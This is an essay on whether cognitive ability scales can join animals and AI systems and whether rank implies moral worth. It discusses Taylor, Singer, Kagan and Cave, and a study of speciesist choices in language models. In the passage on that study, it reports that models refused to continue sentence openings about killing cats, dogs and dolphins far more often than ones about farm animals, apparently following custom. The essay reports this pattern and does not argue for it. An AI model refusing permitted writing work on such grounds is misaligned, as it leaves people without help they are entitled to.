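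In both groups, more able members do better on both tasks. If chance affects the scores equally in both groups, the correlations are also identical, and more tasks of the same kind would produce the same general factor. But the average model scores 20 in the maze, as a rat with an ability of −3 would, and 90 at lever pressing, as a rat with an ability of +4 would. The average model is therefore far below or far above the average rat, depending on the task. Averaging the two results would bring back the problem of how to weight the tasks.

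In Bugaud's text versions of rodent experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-72B beat the rodent estimate at lever pressing but never succeeded in the radial arm maze. This shows how much the model's standing relative to rodents depends on the task, although results from one model can't establish a failure of invariance.

More elaborate statistical methods have the same problem. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* notes that the ability estimates of item-response models depend on the population used to fit the models, so estimates from different populations are not properly comparable, even if both populations took the same tests.

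Combining all the scores in one analysis doesn't help either, because the result would depend on the mix of test-takers. In the invented example, rats do better in the maze and models do better at lever pressing, so in a pool with equal numbers of rats and models, scores on the two tasks would correlate negatively and the general factor would disappear. If the models had been ahead on both tasks, the pool would show a strong factor that mostly reflected whether a test-taker was a rat or a model.

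To join the scales, researchers would need to show that a given model ranks at about the same place among the rats on several varied tasks, and that this rank predicts its results on new tasks. None of the analyses described here does this for organisms and machines. A general score is well supported for people and for the language models tested so far, and more weakly for mice. Among primates, it also summarises average differences between species. These scales are separate, so a crow's rank among crows and a language model's rank among language models do not determine which is more intelligent.

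## Does a higher place on the scale mean greater worth?

If researchers joined these scales and found that a crow was more intelligent than a language model, or the reverse, they would still not know which of the two, if either, matters more. Hochberg says that his classes do not signify superiority. He seems to be separating intelligence from worth, but "superiority" can mean better performance or greater worth.

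The disclaimer can hold for worth but not for performance at every task, since planners reach some goals that pure solvers cannot. A ranking by ability leads to a ranking by worth only with a further moral premise, such as "beings with greater mental abilities count for more", and no test of crows or language models can establish that premise. Leaving it out does not make all systems equal in worth. Hochberg's grid is compatible with the view that every organism has the same worth, with the view that humans matter most, and with the view that crystals do not matter at all.

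Hochberg's vocabulary, however, can suggest that a higher place means greater worth. The grid runs from "basic" to "higher" abilities, and he places physical systems "at the base" and calls cognitively complex animals "higher biological cognitive systems". Humans come last, with a firm "yes" in every row, partly because the rows include creativity and abstraction but not echolocation. In the theory, "higher" mainly describes an ability that depends on other abilities. But many readers already know rankings that put humans near the top, and they may well read the grid as another one.

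### Superior by what standard?

A species can be superior only by some standard. Monsó (2018), in *Humans are superior — by human standards*, points out that humans would come first in a ranking of species by the complexity of what they can communicate. In a ranking by echolocation, bats or dolphins might come first. Both results are predictable because each ranking is based on an ability its winner is known for.

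Monsó thinks fairer standards exist. Individuals of all species try to survive, and humans do this badly compared with tardigrades, microscopic animals that can last thirty years without food or water and several days in outer space. Jellyfish have also survived far longer as a group, for at least 500 million years compared with barely 200,000 for humans. Rollin (2018), in *Human superiority?*, goes further, arguing that in strictly biological terms one species can be superior to another only in surviving and occupying its niche.

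Survival is a less biased standard than language, but it is no better as a measure of worth. Hardly anyone thinks a rescuer should save a tardigrade before a child because tardigrades are hardier. If ranking higher on a fairer standard does not give tardigrades greater worth, anyone who claims that humans have greater worth because they rank higher on language, a standard that favours them, needs a further argument.

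### Taylor's case for equality

In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor (1981) defends an ethics centred on all living things, based on a distinction between merit and inherent worth. Merit is how well someone or something meets a standard, such as playing the piano well or running fast. A being has inherent worth if its good matters for its own sake, whatever its merits. Most people apply this distinction to one another, since they don't think a bad pianist matters less than a good one.

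Taylor argues that people who claim humans have more merit assume what they are trying to prove. They point to reason, creativity and freedom, which are valuable in a human life. But a cheetah that ran only as fast as a person would starve, so speed is more valuable to a cheetah. A person may be better than a monkey at mathematics but worse at climbing trees, and anyone who gives more credit for the mathematics is judging both by the needs of human civilisation.

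Taylor argues that even if only humans can act morally, this does not make them morally better than other species, because moral standards apply only to beings that can follow or break them. A cheetah can't be honest or dishonest, so it has no honesty score to compare with a person's.

The claim that humans have more inherent worth is different because it would hold even for people with no merits. Taylor compares it to hereditary class systems, in which an aristocrat outranked a peasant by birth, regardless of ability. Modern democracies have rejected such ranks among people, but most of their citizens still rank species this way.

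Taylor finds no good argument in the Western tradition that a higher place on the scale means greater worth. The Greeks prized reason, but that shows only how important reason is to human lives, since other creatures live well without it. Descartes gave humans an immaterial soul, but being able to think makes one thing better than another only if thinking is valuable, and it is valuable to the beings that enjoy or use it. The great chain of being depends on a theology that many people do not accept. Taylor concludes that all living things have the same inherent worth.

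That last step is the weakest. Schmidtz, in *Are All Species Equal?* (1998), notes that someone could agree that humans are not superior to other species and still deny that they are equal. Humans might be inferior, or the worth of humans and other species might not be comparable. If it is not comparable, worth would be only a partial order, like the abilities of the crow and the child. Taylor returned to the issue in *Are Humans Superior to Animals and Plants?* (1984), a reply to Louis Lombardi. Taylor granted that Lombardi had explained how humans could conceivably have greater inherent worth, but found no reason to believe that they do. Equality is a sensible default if there is no reason to think that worth differs, so the dispute is about whether there is such a reason.

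Taylor's equality is also limited to living things. The teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* explain that it applies to individual organisms, since only individuals are alive. The slime mould therefore has the same inherent worth as the child, but the argument gives none to a crystal or a language model. On a scale that includes both organisms and AI systems, Taylor's view separates the living from the lifeless instead of ranking worth by level.

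### Replies to Taylor

Schmidtz mainly objects that, if all species are equal, killing a cow is no worse than killing a potato. Taylor allows people to put their vital needs first, which French (1995), in *Against Biospherical Egalitarianism*, considers inconsistent with equality. Schmidtz defends Taylor on this point, because a soldier who kills an enemy to stay alive need not regard the enemy as inferior. This defence explains why people may kill to eat, but not why they should prefer to eat the potato rather than the cow.

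According to Schmidtz, Taylor is wrong to treat one property that all organisms share, having a good of their own, as the only basis of worth. Properties that only some organisms have may also be a basis of worth. A cheetah and a chimpanzee differ in speed by degree, but a chimpanzee can feel and a tree cannot, which looks like a difference in kind.

Schmidtz takes a further argument from Anderson's *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (1993). A plant can grow and be healthy. A pig can do that and also enjoy it. A human, and perhaps a dolphin or an ape, has the pig's capacities and can also reason, so the comparison is between a pig and a "swine-plus". Nobody has to decide whether reasoning is better than growing, because the human can do both.

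This argument applies the cautious rule to worth, and it too depends on capacities nesting. The three broad kinds in the argument do nest, but the capacities on a finer list don't, since bats can echolocate and people can't. The argument also assumes that each extra capacity adds worth, which Taylor denies. It therefore won't persuade Taylor, but it makes it easier for someone who already thinks that mental capacities matter to rank pigs below people.

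French suggests another basis for ranking species, arguing that those with more complex capacities are more vulnerable and that their needs therefore deserve priority. Schmidtz replies that losing a capacity matters only if having it matters, so French still needs a link between capacity and worth. Schmidtz accepts such a link, but he holds that superiority would not justify domination and that people have reason to respect even mice, because mice can feel. He also finds that ranking species at all, even as equals, sometimes "seems like a child's game".

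### Suffering as the basis of worth

The philosopher Peter Singer also rejects a ranking by intelligence, but for a different reason from Taylor's. *Contemporary Debates on the Status of Animals* (2005) explains that, for Singer, only a being that can feel pleasure or pain has interests. A giant sequoia therefore has no interests to consider. Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal weight, whatever the species.

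In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978), Bonnie Steinbock sets out how Singer argues from human equality to equal consideration for animals. Because people differ greatly in ability, he interprets human equality as a demand that everyone's interests receive equal consideration unless there is a moral reason against it. If a difference in intelligence between two people doesn't justify unequal consideration, Singer sees no ground for saying that it does between a person and a pig. He calls the failure to extend equal consideration to other species "speciesism", by analogy with racism.

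Steinbock disagrees that the capacity to suffer is all that ultimately matters. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, she thinks humans have special worth because they desire self-respect and are capable of autonomy, moral responsibility and altruism. The usual objection is that some humans lack these capacities. A newborn baby, for example, has less of them than many adult animals appear to have.

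Schmidtz suggests that a person could avoid this problem by holding that rationality gives worth to humanity as a type, and so to every human, including those who are not rational. We already choose mice over chimpanzees for experiments because of what mice and chimpanzees are typically like, without testing each animal. Judging by type is a reasonable policy for people who know little about the individuals involved, but it is less convincing once they know more. If a particular chimpanzee can reason and a particular human can't, it is unclear why the abilities of other members of their species should decide how much each of them counts.

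Ability can still matter indirectly on Singer's view, because it affects which interests a being has. An animal that can anticipate an operation may dread it for days, and so may suffer more in total than an animal that cannot. But an hour of its pain does not count for more than an hour of the same pain in the other animal.

None of the tests described earlier measures whether a system can feel. If Singer is right, a system's place on the scale is irrelevant to its worth, since a language model could outscore every person on every test and have no worth, while a creature that failed them all would still count if it could suffer.

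### Kagan's hierarchy

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan defends the premise that Taylor and Singer reject. He argues that the features that make a being count morally come in degrees, so some beings have them to a greater extent or in a more sophisticated form. Unless something prevents it, beings that have more of these features should count for more. He concludes that people have a higher moral status than other animals because they have these features to a greater extent, and that some animals have a higher status than others for the same reason.

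Kagan calls the opposing view, that similar interests have equal weight no matter whose they are, "unitarianism". The two views can recommend different actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog has a pain of 10 units, a person has a pain of 6, and a doctor can relieve only one of them. A unitarian who wants to relieve the most pain would help the dog. If a dog's pain counts for half as much as a person's, the dog's pain equals 5 units of the person's and the person comes first. If it counts for 0.8 as much, it equals 8 units and the dog still comes first.

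Both of those weights put dogs below people, so the order alone does not tell the doctor what to do. A scale of ability levels gives only an order, but Kagan's view of moral status requires weights, or at least rules about who comes first and when. Someone who accepts every step of his argument would still have to get those weights or rules from somewhere other than the scale.

Kagan admits that his view has uncomfortable consequences. A being that had the relevant features to a greater extent than people do would count for more than people. He finds this humbling but acceptable, and the same reasoning would apply to a machine with those features. Humans with very severe cognitive impairments would have a lower status than other humans, though he thinks the fact that they could have been persons raises it somewhat. Even ordinary adults differ a little in their mental capacities, which suggests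 that some count slightly more than others.

To avoid that last result, Kagan argues that moral rules have to suit people's limited knowledge and motivation. People could not apply a scale with hundreds of grades, but they could manage perhaps half a dozen broad levels, usually assigned by species, and all ordinary adults would share one. As an illustration, he puts dolphins, whales, squid and great apes just below persons, followed by dogs, pigs and parrots, and then rabbits, cows and squirrels. "Other birds" share the next level with fish and reptiles, and insects and spiders come last.

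Kagan's list places crows, which fall under "other birds", with goldfish, two levels below parrots. Yet crows find hidden food about as well as parrots and great apes do. Kagan stresses that the list is only an illustration and that he knows too little about animals' capacities to draw the real divisions. But if worth depends on ability, a psychologist's error in ranking crows could lead to an error about how much their suffering counts.

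Kagan's argument also has critics among philosophers. In a review essay, van der Deijl and a co-author reject two of its central premises, including one about moral standing. Kagan does not use the hierarchy to defend how people treat animals now, which he calls a moral horror. He thinks animals count for less than people but for far more than people usually acknowledge.

| Philosopher | What gives a being worth | Does greater mental ability add to it? |
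|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Being alive, with a good of its own | No |
| Singer | The capacity to feel pleasure or pain | No, though it can affect what is at stake |
| Steinbock | Autonomy, moral responsibility and similar capacities, as well as the capacity to suffer | Yes, for those capacities |
| Schmidtz | Several properties, some of which only some species have | It can, at least for a species as a type |
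| Kagan | Mental features that come in degrees | Yes, unless something prevents it |

Hochberg's disclaimer is consistent with the views in the first two rows. Someone who holds one of the other views could accept his classification of abilities but reject the disclaimer, at least for the abilities they think confer worth.

### Is "intelligence" already a word of praise?

Some writers think that the word "intelligence" itself connects ability and worth, without the separate moral premise that has so far seemed necessary. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, describes it as a "thick concept", one that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, since calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. If "intelligent" works in the same way, ranking something high on a scale of intelligence also praises it, even if the scale comes with a disclaimer about worth.

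Cave's evidence is historical. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that people who lack reason are slaves by nature, and that those with more reason should rule those with less, as men should rule women and humans should rule animals. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans cared more about piety and noble birth than about mental ability. Mental ability regained political importance from the seventeenth century onwards, when republicans wanted talent to replace birth as the qualification for power, and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest.

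Nineteenth-century scientists tried and failed to support the existing racial and social rankings by measuring skulls. Francis Galton then tried to measure mental ability more directly. He also coined the word "eugenics" for the project of getting supposedly superior people to have more children and others fewer. In 1905 Alfred Binet designed a test to find French children who needed special education. American psychologists who supported eugenics turned his test into a way of ranking everyone. During the First World War the US Army tested 1.75 million people, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to rank what he called race groups, with "Nordic" people at the top. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

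One reply is that a word's history does not fix its present use. Tests like Binet's, for example, were used both to find children who needed help and to exclude immigrants. Cave concedes part of this. He takes no side on the science of general intelligence and accepts that its misuse does not discredit the whole field.

His stronger claim is that the old associations survive. He cites studies in which people, including American college students and Dutch teachers, associated different racial groups with different degrees of intelligence. These studies are good evidence that prejudice about who is intelligent persists, but weaker evidence about the word "intelligence" itself, since a person could hold that prejudice without thinking that less intelligent people matter less.

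The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield also calls intelligence a normative concept, according to The Agora Collective's article *What is Fundamental Intelligence?*, which paraphrases his remarks in a public debate. He argues that we call planning, curiosity and cooperation intelligent because we value them. This is plausible and would explain why these abilities appear on lists while others do not. But we can value a behaviour without giving more moral weight to whoever displays it. Concert audiences value good piano playing, but few of them think that a pianist's pain matters more than anyone else's. In Taylor's terms, calling a being intelligent may be a judgement of its merit and not of its inherent worth.

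### How people and language models judge

Psychologists can test whether people infer greater worth from greater ability by describing two individuals, varying their species and mental capacity separately, and asking which one to save. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, put such dilemmas to seven language models and compared the answers with those of 296 Americans from an earlier study. In each dilemma, two individuals had a fatal disease and there was medicine for only one. Both were described as having the same capacity to suffer.

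| Choice | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee, equal mental capacity | Human | No preference in all seven |
| Human with lower capacity or chimpanzee with higher | Human | Chimpanzee in five, no preference in two |
| Human with higher capacity or chimpanzee with lower | Human | Human in six |
| Two individuals of the same species, one with higher capacity | Slightly favoured higher capacity | Nearly all strongly favoured higher capacity |

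The people judged worth mainly by species. They favoured the human even when the chimpanzee was more capable, and capacity made only a small difference when they chose between two humans or two chimpanzees. The models judged mainly by capacity, at least in these dilemmas.

People can prefer the more capable individual without relying on Kagan's premise, and that preference is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who gives equal weight to equal interests might still save the individual who would get more out of the years ahead. The dilemmas held the capacity to suffer constant, but the individuals could still differ in other things that a longer or richer life might contain.

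It is also uncertain how robust the models' preference is. The descriptions mentioned little except species and mental capacity, so capacity was an obvious basis for an answer. Jotautaitė and colleagues don't know whether the models would have favoured an irrelevant trait just as readily if the question had emphasised it. The original questionnaires were probably also in the models' training data. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

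Other results in the same study fit this pattern less well. In a dilemma about two sinking boats, the models nearly always chose to save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children showed. If the value of lives adds up, this choice implies that a dog's life is worth less than a hundredth of a human's. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the choices reflect an assumption that humans have much greater mental capacity.

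The researchers also gave four models openings such as "Killing a pig" and asked them to continue. For pigs, cows and chickens, the models went along with the statement about 59% of the time on average. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they refused about 95% of the time. Capacity is a poor explanation for this difference, since pigs and dogs share a level in Kagan's illustrative ranking. It probably has more to do with which animals people in Western countries eat. These models therefore followed custom rather than ability unless a question made ability prominent.

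### Reporting a scale without implying worth

Researchers can't stop readers from linking moral worth to ability, but they can avoid encouraging it. To test how much presentation matters, an experiment could show one group of readers the scores as a ladder and another group the same scores as separate profiles, then give both groups rescue dilemmas like those above. If the ladder group were more willing to sacrifice the lower-ranked animal, that would be direct evidence that presentation affects judgements of worth.

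The simplest change is to name the ability. Others can check the claim that "crows found food that an experimenter had moved inside a container, and four species of lemur did not", and it sounds less like a verdict on lemurs than "crows are more intelligent". Likewise, a table could label planning "requires solving" instead of "higher", since that is what Hochberg means by the term. This will not remove all the praise, because words such as "creativity" and "self-control" are also complimentary.

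Stating an organism's or AI system's niche helps keep readers from mistaking the lack of an ability, such as a bacterium's inability to plan, for a defect. It helps less when two systems pursue the same goal, or when a system, such as a language model, has no clear niche. Excusing a model's failure at a task its developers built it to do would be misleading.

Showing that some pairs are unranked helps counter the habit of reading every list as a ranking. If a crow is better at some abilities and a language model at others, a diagram can place them side by side, with lines only between systems where one is at least as good as the other at everything. But some pairs will still be ranked under this cautious rule, and a reader who thinks that ability confers worth can draw conclusions about those, perhaps with more confidence because the comparison was so careful.

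Finally, researchers can leave the top of the scale open by adding abilities that people lack and by allowing scores above human level on the abilities already listed. Such a scale favors humans less, but it doesn't settle whether a higher place means greater worth. Anyone who bases human superiority on intelligence would then have to accept that a more intelligent machine might matter more than a person, or find another justification.
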